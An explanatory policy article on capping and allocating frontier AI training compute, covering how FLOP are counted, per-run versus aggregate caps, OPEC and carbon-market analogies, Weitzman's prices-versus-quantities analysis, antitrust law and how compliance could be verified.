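# Caps and National Quotas on Frontier AI Training Compute

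## What it means to cap training compute

A cap on training compute limits how much computation developers may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Proposed caps are meant for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which a small number of companies build in very large data centres. In some proposals, the cap falls each year. In some, governments also divide the permitted total among countries, and then among companies. The aim is to slow the growth of AI capabilities, or at least to control its pace deliberately, so that safety research and regulation have time to catch up.

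### Counting the compute of a training run

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds text or other data through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. One such process from start to finish is called a training run. The first part, pretraining, gives the model its general ability to predict text. Developers then refine the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, together called post-training.

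Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In a week at that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

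Real clusters fall short of peak speed, because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. The count therefore needs a factor for utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on average:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × running time in seconds

A cluster of 100,000 A100s running for 13 weeks, or 7.86 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation would perform 100,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.86 × 10⁶ ≈ 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 10²⁶. Nvidia's later H100, often used as a yardstick for other chips, is roughly three times as fast at the same kind of arithmetic, so about 32,000 of them could do the same training in 13 weeks. Half as many chips would take twice as long. An inspector who knows only the number of chips in a building can therefore tell how fast a developer could train, but needs the running time and utilisation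 to tell how much training took place.

Developers have increased several of these factors at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, attributes the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 to more chips per cluster (about 1.7 times a year), longer runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times), according to Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, an article on an investors' website. Together, the three rates multiply to about 3.6 times a year, a little below Epoch's figure of four to five times a year for total growth since 2010. At four times a year, the compute used in the largest run grows tenfold in about 20 months.

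### Why compute is the usual target

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest of these for a government to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data, algorithms and trained models can be copied at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. A large training run often needs thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. The amount of computation is also a number that an operator can report and an outsider can check.

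The supply chain for advanced chips is also narrow. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint by members of an interdisciplinary research group, points out that a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make these chips, and that ASML buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. The researchers concede that an evader with one computer and a small model may escape detection. But they argue that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond today's largest models, along with a convincing explanation of what the chips were doing.

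A cap on training compute is useful only if compute is related to what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler add that compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before a run starts, but can test ability only once a model exists.

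Developers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress, so a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model over time. Computing power also continues to improve results after pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent of the pretraining compute in the models they knew of in 2024. A finished model can also give better answers if it uses more computation on each question. The computation a model performs in use is called inference, and a cap on training alone does not limit it. Heffernan puts inference at roughly two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026.

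### Thresholds, caps and quotas

A *threshold* is an amount of compute above which a developer takes on duties. Under Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission under Article 52. Under Article 55 it must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its infrastructure against attack. A provider that does all this may train with any amount of compute. The United States had a comparable reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations under an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

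Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that warrant a closer look. In their view, compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt, because it is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They do allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, as long as a regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A cap relies on compute much more heavily, because the regulator refuses a training run for its size before anyone has seen what the resulting model can do.

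A *per-run cap* limits the compute used in any single training run and is the same for everyone. If the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP, a company can still do ten runs of that size in a year, as can its competitors, and nobody has to decide how much compute each company gets.

An *aggregate cap* limits the total compute that all parties use in a period. A total of 10²⁷ FLOP a year allows ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it also allows one run of 10²⁷, which the per-run cap would rule out. A government worried about the single most powerful model would therefore want a per-run cap, perhaps alongside an aggregate one. The aggregate cap is more useful if the concern is the combined pace of research, but it is politically harder because someone must divide the total among the parties.

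A *quota* is one country's or company's share of the cap. If two countries split a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP by 60% and 40%, their quotas are 6 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each government can divide its quota into permits, which are rights to use a stated amount of the capped compute, and can decide whether holders may sell them.

### Stocks, flows and finite reserves

Much of the economic reasoning about quotas that decline over time comes from oil. An oilfield is a finite reserve. Burning the oil uses it up permanently, but whatever the owner leaves in the ground this year is still there next year.

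Chips are a *stock*, a quantity that exists at a given moment. They are durable, so a chip that trains one model this month can train another the next. Chips produce a *flow* of chip-hours, a quantity per unit of time. Chip-hours cannot be stored, so if a chip stands idle for an hour, that hour of computation is lost. Training a model today does not reduce the chip-hours available in 2030, and factories keep adding to the stock. Chips do fail and fall behind newer designs, but that is ordinary depreciation of equipment.

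Unlike an oil quota, which can save oil for later, a training cap saves no computation. It restricts one use of the chips and leaves them available for others. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean suggest limiting the share of its compute that an AI company spends on capabilities research, the work of making models more able. In their example, the share spent on capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share spent on serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. The company has the same chips as before, and the idle share stays at 7 per cent.

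Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting research to 15 per cent of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They expect this rapid acceleration in AI progress once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. The limit applies to a share of compute, so it is neither a per-run cap nor an aggregate cap, and a company that doubles its chips may double its research compute too.

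Chips that serve customers' requests during a cap could return to frontier training soon after it lapsed. This build-up of hardware and know-how is called *compute overhang*, and a depleted oilfield has no close equivalent. To deal with it, the researchers who wrote in Mint propose a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones, while governments phased out the older hardware. They believe such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

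### Where the matter stands in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding cap on training compute is known to exist in any country or between countries. The closest thing to one is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in both houses of the US Congress in late September. The House bill covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and would forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune them until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. During that pause, 10²⁵ operations would in effect be a per-run cap, set at the same figure the EU uses as a threshold.

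The bill's permanent ban applies to superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and gives no compute figure. Neither bill has left committee. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January.

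Pressure for some kind of slowdown has also come from inside the industry. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked for US support of an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Their request does not specify what the limit should be or whether it should apply to compute.

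In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace and proposing three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, joint action by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace, and coordination with China on safety while export controls stay in force. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), outlines possible legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei still regards a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". According to an Associated Press report on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety and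 security. Anthropic meanwhile delayed pretraining its latest model by at least six weeks, to January.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and on other measurements. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) welcome the idea but rank it below other pacing proposals, partly because developers could game the measure. Amodei and Pachocki both want limits, but on a model's abilities or predictions rather than on the number of operations. Limits on inputs have support elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats restrictions on companies' inputs and methods, including compute, as the most representative case for pacing so far, but adds that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like.

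The Trump administration opposes binding rules of this kind. Its Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke against global regulation that could constrain AI, while China's president, Xi Jinping, urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The White House has preferred voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

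In late September, Washington and Beijing agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has described its aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and opening a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These aims do not include a ceiling on training. Bessent also said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents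 are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

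## Deciding whether to limit the quantity at all

Producers limit output to raise the price they receive, while governments limit it when production harms people who neither make nor buy the product. The two reasons are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same quota. Most of the experience with national production quotas comes from oil exporters, who set them to raise prices. A cap on training compute needs to be justified by harm to third parties instead.

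### Holding back output to raise the price

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell an identical product. Each unit costs 10 to make, and the market price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is their combined output. If A makes a units and B makes b units, A's profit is (90 − a − b) × a, which is largest when a = (90 − b)/2. Likewise, B's profit is largest when b = (90 − a)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm makes 30 units. The price is then 40, and each firm earns a profit of (40 − 10) × 30 = 900.

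The firms would earn more by acting together. Their joint profit, (90 − Q) × Q, peaks at Q = 45, so they agree on a quota of 22.5 each. The price rises to 55 and each firm earns 45 × 22.5 = 1,012.5. But if B keeps to its quota, A's most profitable output is (90 − 22.5)/2 = 33.75.

| | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
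| Both keep the quota | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| Only A cheats | 33.75 | 22.5 | 43.75 | about 1,139 | about 759 |

A's best output is above its quota whenever B makes less than 45, so neither firm has a reason to comply in a single round, though firms that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating later. The agreement lowers buyers' surplus, the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay, by 787.5. The two firms together gain only 225, so the quota reduces total value by 562.5.

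### How well oil exporters have kept their quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has assigned production quotas to its members since 1982. Colgan (2014), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, found that members as a group exceeded their quotas in 96 per cent of months between 1982 and 2009. The nine principal members exceeded theirs by an average of 10 per cent, or 1.8 million barrels a day, although Colgan notes that another economist put the excess at 4 per cent for a different period.

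Some cheating would do little harm to a cartel that expected it and set its quotas lower to compensate. Colgan therefore also tested whether production changed when quotas did. Changes in the quotas explained at most 1.8 per cent of the month-to-month variation in the group's output. Countries that joined OPEC kept raising production at almost the same rate as before. Once Colgan controlled for oil wealth per person, investment risk and other factors, members extracted their reserves about as fast as comparable non-members.

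The Cato Institute's *OPEC Theater* has similar figures for 1993 to 2007. OPEC members produced more than their quotas nearly 80 per cent of the time and carried out, on average, 29 per cent of each change they had agreed to. Compliance looked better from 2017 to 2022, but the pandemic had cut demand and several countries had quotas above what they could produce. The six countries whose quotas were usually below their capacity produced too much 66 per cent of the time.

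Michael Levi, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *OPEC Paper Tiger New Study Says Yes*, objected that Colgan had failed to show an effect with 90 per cent confidence, which is different from showing that there is none. Levi also suspected that a country that has decided to underinvest in oil is under less pressure to improve its investment climate. If so, Colgan's control for investment risk could hide some of OPEC's influence.

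Other evidence suggests that OPEC countries do hold oil back. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, by Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, compared the actual oil market with a simulated competitive one and estimated that OPEC's market power had cut carbon dioxide emissions by more than 67 billion tonnes between 1970 and 2021. Both results can be true, because a large, low-cost producer can limit its output without a quota, and Colgan found weak signs that Saudi Arabia does so. The formal quotas seem to have had little effect.

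That isn't surprising, since OPEC has no system for monitoring production and no established way to enforce its quotas, as the Cato Institute points out. Its record is therefore mainly evidence about unenforced quotas. The European Union's carbon market has both monitoring and penalties. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) reports that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 per cent since it began in 2005, although regulators issued too many permits at first. Other climate policies contributed to that fall, so the cap doesn't account for all of it.

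### Limiting output to prevent harm

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. A seller who doesn't pay for the harm has no reason to count it, and so produces too much. The usual remedy was a tax equal to the harm, which Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. John Dales added tradable permits in 1968. Weitzman (2018) recounts this history in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*.

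Suppose each unit in the example also does 45 of harm to bystanders. Its full cost is then 10 + 45 = 55, and the best total output is 45 units, where buyers value the last unit at 55. This is the same total that the cartel chose. The quota still loses 562.5 of value by cutting 15 units of output, but it also avoids 675 of harm, for a net gain of 112.5.

The match depends entirely on the harm I chose for the example. If the harm were 10 per unit, the best total would be 80, and even the competing firms would make too little. If it were 60, the best total would be 30, and the cartel's quota would be too loose. Producers who set a quota to raise profits have no reason to choose the best total, though they may still do some good by accident. Asker and colleagues value the climate damage that OPEC's market power avoided at about $4 trillion, more than the loss from the distorted pattern of production.

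AI companies would have a private reason to want a cap on training compute, since scarcer frontier models sell for more. Customers, smaller developers and other countries would lose from this and get nothing in return. They could reasonably accept a cap only if frontier training threatens them with harm that developers don't pay for. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk from frontier development as a possible AI externality, along with more familiar ones such as higher electricity prices and leaks of personal data.

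### Who keeps the scarcity rent

A cap can serve a sound public purpose and still enrich incumbents. In the example, the quota holds the price at 55 while a unit costs 10 to make. Firms that get the quota for free keep the difference of 45 on each of 45 units, or 2,025 in total. Similarly, if frontier training becomes scarce, permits to do it become valuable. A government that gave permits away in proportion to past training would give today's leading developers an asset that newcomers would have to buy from them.

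Governments can pass money to the public by selling the permits. In Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and co-authors, countries cap the production of computing hardware and robots, sell permits to the highest bidder and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats this as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Ownership of the machines stays concentrated under this arrangement.

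Although a per-run cap involves no permits, it could still benefit the leading developers. None would have to fear that a rival would train a model ten times larger, and each could save the money it would have spent keeping up. But smaller developers could catch up once the largest training runs stopped growing. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, expect limits to help outsiders, because the industry's reliance on ever more computing resources has marginalized academics and smaller companies. The market they propose would reward efficiency, and they are concerned with access and energy use rather than catastrophe.

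### When competitors agree the limit themselves

To a competition lawyer, an agreement among AI companies to limit training would look much like the quota of 22.5. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and American courts generally condemn a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output without considering whether it had benefits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements that limit production, technical development or investment.

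Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful in that trade. Agreements to hold back technology can also lead to a lawsuit. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement.

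Antitrust law still leaves several ways to limit training. A company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining its latest model, because the law's ban covers agreements between companies. Companies may also ask a government to limit them all, since American law protects joint lobbying even when the lobbyists want less competition. A government-imposed limit is much safer legally. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that restricted raisin sales to support their price, because the state itself had imposed the restriction. In 1981 an American appeals court declined to hear a trade union's price-fixing case against OPEC, reasoning that courts should not judge the acts of foreign states. Congress can also write an exemption, as it did in the Defense Production Act for certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors.

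Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private pact but a small one to a statute or treaty. A statute may still not serve the public, because companies can lawfully lobby for a cap to protect their profits. To judge their motive, I would look at the terms they ask for. Free permits based on past use and rules that keep out newcomers fit a profit motive, while auctions and a cap that restricts the leaders most fit a public purpose.

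### Fixing the quantity or fixing the price

A government that wants less frontier training can cap it, or tax each operation and let developers decide how much training to do. With perfect knowledge, the right tax and the right cap give the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which does better when the government is unsure what the restriction will cost.

His formula is written for something desirable, such as clean air. For compute, the desirable thing is restraint, meaning operations that developers forgo. Its cost is the value of the models they would have trained, and its benefit is the harm avoided. The expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

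Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

where:

- Δ is the expected net benefit under the best price minus that under the best quantity, so a positive value favours the tax;
- σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of restraint;
- C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as restraint increases, a positive number;
- B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes as restraint increases. It is negative, because each extra unit of restraint prevents less harm than the last.

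If C″ = 1 and σ² = 1, marginal cost might, for instance, turn out one unit higher or lower than expected, with equal probability. Under a cap, restraint stays at its target in both cases. Under a tax, developers exercise one unit less restraint when marginal cost is high and one unit more when it is low. This flexibility lowers expected costs by σ²/(2C″) = 0.5, but missing the target changes expected benefits by σ²B″/(2C″²), which is B″/2 here.

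If B″ = −3, the loss is 1.5 and Δ = 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the cap is better. If B″ = −0.5, the loss is 0.25 and Δ = 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25, so the tax is better. The sign of Δ depends only on whether marginal benefit is steeper than marginal cost. A larger σ² increases the loss from choosing the wrong policy but doesn't change which policy is better.

For AI, a steep marginal benefit means that harm rises sharply once models pass some level of capability. If models above that level can cause a disaster, a tax is dangerous, because a developer that expects large enough profits will pay it and train one anyway. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would select the cheapest airlines, but too few planes might turn up. If the harm from extra compute instead grows gradually, through small increases in fraud or electricity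 prices, a tax lets the most valuable training go ahead and makes developers pay for the damage.

The argument that steeply rising harm favors a cap depends on having some idea of where the steep rise starts. Suppose that point is equally likely to lie anywhere across a wide range of training compute. Each additional operation within the range then adds the same small chance of crossing it, so the *expected* marginal harm is constant, which is the textbook case for a tax. If the harm is catastrophic, though, that tax might have to be enormous, and the government would have to put a price on catastrophe to set it.

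Weitzman's main formula assumes that surprises about the costs and benefits of restraint are unrelated. In AI they may well arrive together, which is another reason to favour a cap, even when harm is gradual. A better training method makes each operation more profitable, so restraint costs more, but it may also make each operation more dangerous, so restraint is worth more. A tax would then permit extra training just when the danger had grown. Weitzman's correction subtracts the covariance of the two surprises, divided by C″, from Δ. In the example with B″ = −0.5, a covariance of 0.5 changes Δ from +0.25 to −0.25, which favours the cap. A safety breakthrough that made training both more profitable and less dangerous would have the opposite effect.

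Governments can also combine the two instruments. *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change* (2010) recommends a tax rate that rises with the quantity wherever expected marginal damage rises. For compute, that could mean a low rate on ordinary runs and a much higher one on the largest, which would work almost like a per-run cap without requiring an exact cut-off.

### The AI taxes on offer

Most of the taxes under discussion in 2026 have other purposes. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* reports that the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood distinguish between taxing the final users of AI and taxing computing resources. Many supporters want the revenue to fund a basic income in case AI takes people's jobs. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on inference at the point of sale to protect government tax bases. The surcharge might reduce training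 indirectly by making finished models less profitable, but it wouldn't target the training runs that a cap is meant to stop.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, doubts that any tax would do much against a sudden jump in capability. He also expects anything short of a very heavy tax to cause little delay, because the price of compute is falling quickly. If the price of an operation falls by a third in a year, for example, a 50 per cent tax leaves developers paying what they paid the year before. A government could keep raising the rate to restrain the use of compute, but a cap would limit the quantity directly.

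### Harm that accumulates

Carbon dioxide causes damage by accumulating in the atmosphere over decades. One year's emissions are small compared with what is already there, so the damage from an extra tonne hardly depends on how much the world emits that year, and the marginal benefit of cutting emissions is nearly flat. *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* (Newell and Pizer, 1998) extended Weitzman's comparison to such cases and found that, for greenhouse gases, a price would yield several times the net benefits of a quantity limit.

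Accumulated AI know-how seems to behave like a stock, because methods and trained models persist and others build on them. Newell and Pizer mention research and development as an area with stock effects. But their general preference for prices has exceptions, including cases where the stock is less than twenty times the yearly flow, or where benefits and costs diverge by more than 10 per cent a year.

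Training compute seems to fall well within the first exception. If the yearly total grows fourfold each year, roughly as the compute used in the largest runs has, then all earlier years together come to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of the current year's amount. Growth would have to slow to about 5 per cent a year before the accumulated stock reached twenty times the yearly flow. Cumulative compute is only a rough measure of know-how, but a single year of frontier training can change the total a great deal. And if the main worry is the most capable model, the sum of past training matters less than the size of the next run. I therefore don't think climate policy's preference for taxes carries over to training compute.

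Economists also disagree about the climate case. In *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, Karp and Traeger (2018) argue that a new technology changes both present and future costs. The change in future costs affects future pollution, and therefore the damage from emitting today. Costs and benefits then move together, as they might with a better training method, and quotas can beat taxes under plausible assumptions.

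The choice between a price and a quantity also depends on how often governments can revise the policy. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, find that prices are never preferable if firms can trade permits across time and the government updates the quantity in the public interest. Quantities can lose this advantage when politics distorts the updates. In Weitzman's 2018 model, which doesn't allow updates in the middle of a regulatory period, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity works better than letting firms save and borrow permits. A cap on AI would need frequent revision, so I would put more weight on whether the regulator can revise it competently than on the exact slopes of the marginal cost and benefit curves.

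### The case against any limit

Slower AI progress delays medical treatments, scientific discoveries and cheaper services. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that automation raises productivity, which lowers prices and lets people consume more, and that AI is extremely unlikely to cause mass unemployment. A training cap would sacrifice fewer of these benefits than a limit on all computing, because chips would remain available for other uses, but it would still delay the benefits that only better models can provide.

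Whether delaying advanced AI is worthwhile depends on how much risk the delay removes. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, and a one-year delay removes one of those years. The delay loses about 1 per cent of the total benefit, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. Someone who thinks the original risk is below 1 per cent should therefore reject the delay, while someone who thinks it is 10 per cent should ask whether an extra year of safety work would remove more than a tenth of it. This calculation leaves out people who would have benefited but die during the delay, so it favours delay more than some critics would accept.

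Another objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the same number of operations might train a weather model or a system that can break into computer networks. Christoph, who favours a compute market, concedes that "Compute is not harm". He would set a total for high-stakes runs and adjust each developer's permit requirement after independent evaluations. With a multiplier of 0.8, for instance, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for only 8 × 10²⁵. This would match permits more closely to danger, but it would also bring back the arguments about how dangerous a model is, which counting operations had avoided. A crude measure may be good enough if the worst risks come from very large runs, but it is much harder to defend if small runs can soon produce equally dangerous models.

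The remaining objection is that restraint by some developers helps the others. In the two-firm example, if A alone cuts its output from 30 to 22.5, B raises its own from 30 to 33.75, which cancels half the cut. A's profit falls to 759 and B's rises to 1,139. The same happens in oil. NBER's *Limits on OPEC Output Increase Global Oil Production Costs* (2017) reports that OPEC's restraint moved production to costlier producers elsewhere, and NBER's *The Environmental Benefits of OPEC's Collusive Behavior* (2025) adds that these producers tend to pollute more. Extracting and refining a barrel emits about 0.63 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the United States, against about 0.54 in Saudi Arabia. If a compute cap restrained careful developers and moved frontier training to careless ones, it could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

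In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They want policies that avoid penalising cautious companies and countries or concentrating power in a few firms. For now, they recommend preparing by improving the technology for checking compliance and extending America's lead over China. If pacing proves necessary, they would use incentives to shift companies' resources away from the riskiest research.

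Supporters of a cap can reply that developers outside it need advanced chips to take advantage of the leaders' restraint, and that few companies can make those chips. An outsider who is years behind also can't immediately carry out the most dangerous training runs that the leaders give up. This reply is strong while member countries control the chip supply, but weakens as others learn to make competitive chips or to train good models with fewer of them.

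## Choosing what to count

A regulator that wants to cap compute must decide what to count. It could measure the number of chips leaving the factory, the number a company owns, the speed of a data centre, or the number of operations a developer performs in training. It could instead limit the share of each company's compute that goes into making models more capable, whatever the total.

| Unit | What a cap on it limits | Who can measure it | What it leaves out | Must someone divide it? |
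|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | The size of the largest single run | The developer; a cloud provider can estimate it | The number of runs, small experiments, use of finished models | No |
| Total training FLOP per year | The combined volume of training | A regulator with records from every developer | Better methods, use of finished models | Yes |
| FLOP/s of a cluster | How fast one site can train | The operator; outsiders can estimate it from power use | Longer runs, several sites working together | No, if every cluster has the same limit |
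| Chips owned | The hardware one party holds | The owner and the chip seller | Rented chips, and what the chips do | Yes, if the cap is a total |
| Chips produced | Growth of the world's stock | Manufacturers and their suppliers | Chips that already exist | Yes, if there are several producers |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities | How a company splits its compute | The company, with auditors inside it | Growth in the company's total compute | No |

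Outsiders can count chips more easily than operations, but a chip count gives them less information about training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as things an inspector could examine. All three describe what the hardware could do, not which task it performed.

### One large run or a hundred small ones

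Suppose a law forbids any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company could legally carry out one hundred runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each, for a total of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be 100 times the limit. The hundred runs and the single run would take the same number of chip-hours if the chips were equally fast and equally busy.

According to scaling laws, the single large run should produce a more capable model than any of the hundred small ones. But the company could still advance the field by using 99 of the small runs to compare training methods and applying the best method in the last run. If that method is three times as efficient as the old one, the final model will match one that would previously have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though no run exceeded the cap.

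An aggregate cap of 10²⁷ FLOP a year would stop a single company after a hundred runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each. With several companies, someone would have to divide the cap among them. An equal split among five would give each 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or twenty runs. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per run doesn't have to be divided, and each company can obey it without knowing what the others do. But if five companies each did a hundred runs a year, their total would reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

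A per-run cap needs a careful definition of a run. Otherwise, a developer could evade a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP by stopping there, saving the parameters and calling the rest of the training a second run. The count has to include all the compute used on a model's parameters since training began. The EU's AI Act takes this approach by basing its threshold on the cumulative compute used for training.

A regulator can verify a run's training compute afterwards, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. But Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union, the United States and Britain have so far all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

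Cloud providers could supply a count of compute use, because their billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But each provider sees only its own machines, and a developer that owns its data centres may not use a provider. Software can also recognise training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Even at that accuracy, flagged jobs would still need checking. If a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about every kind of job, and 50 jobs in 1,000 are training, it will flag about 48 training jobs and about 48 others.

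A meter on the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record floating-point operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. A tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

### Counting the hardware

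A limit on a cluster's speed sets a minimum time for a run of a given size. The American order of October 2023 required reports on clusters with fast internal networking that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, the speed of roughly 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that speed performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days and 10²⁷ in about 290. A developer under such a limit can therefore do a larger run by training for longer or by spreading the run over several clusters. The regulator must also specify a number format, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

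The number of chips a company owns is a poor guide to how many it uses, because companies also rent them. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. They made up a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The US Commerce Department's rule of 16 November counts access instead of ownership. It requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that lets Chinese companies use more than about 760 H100-equivalents. It doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent there.

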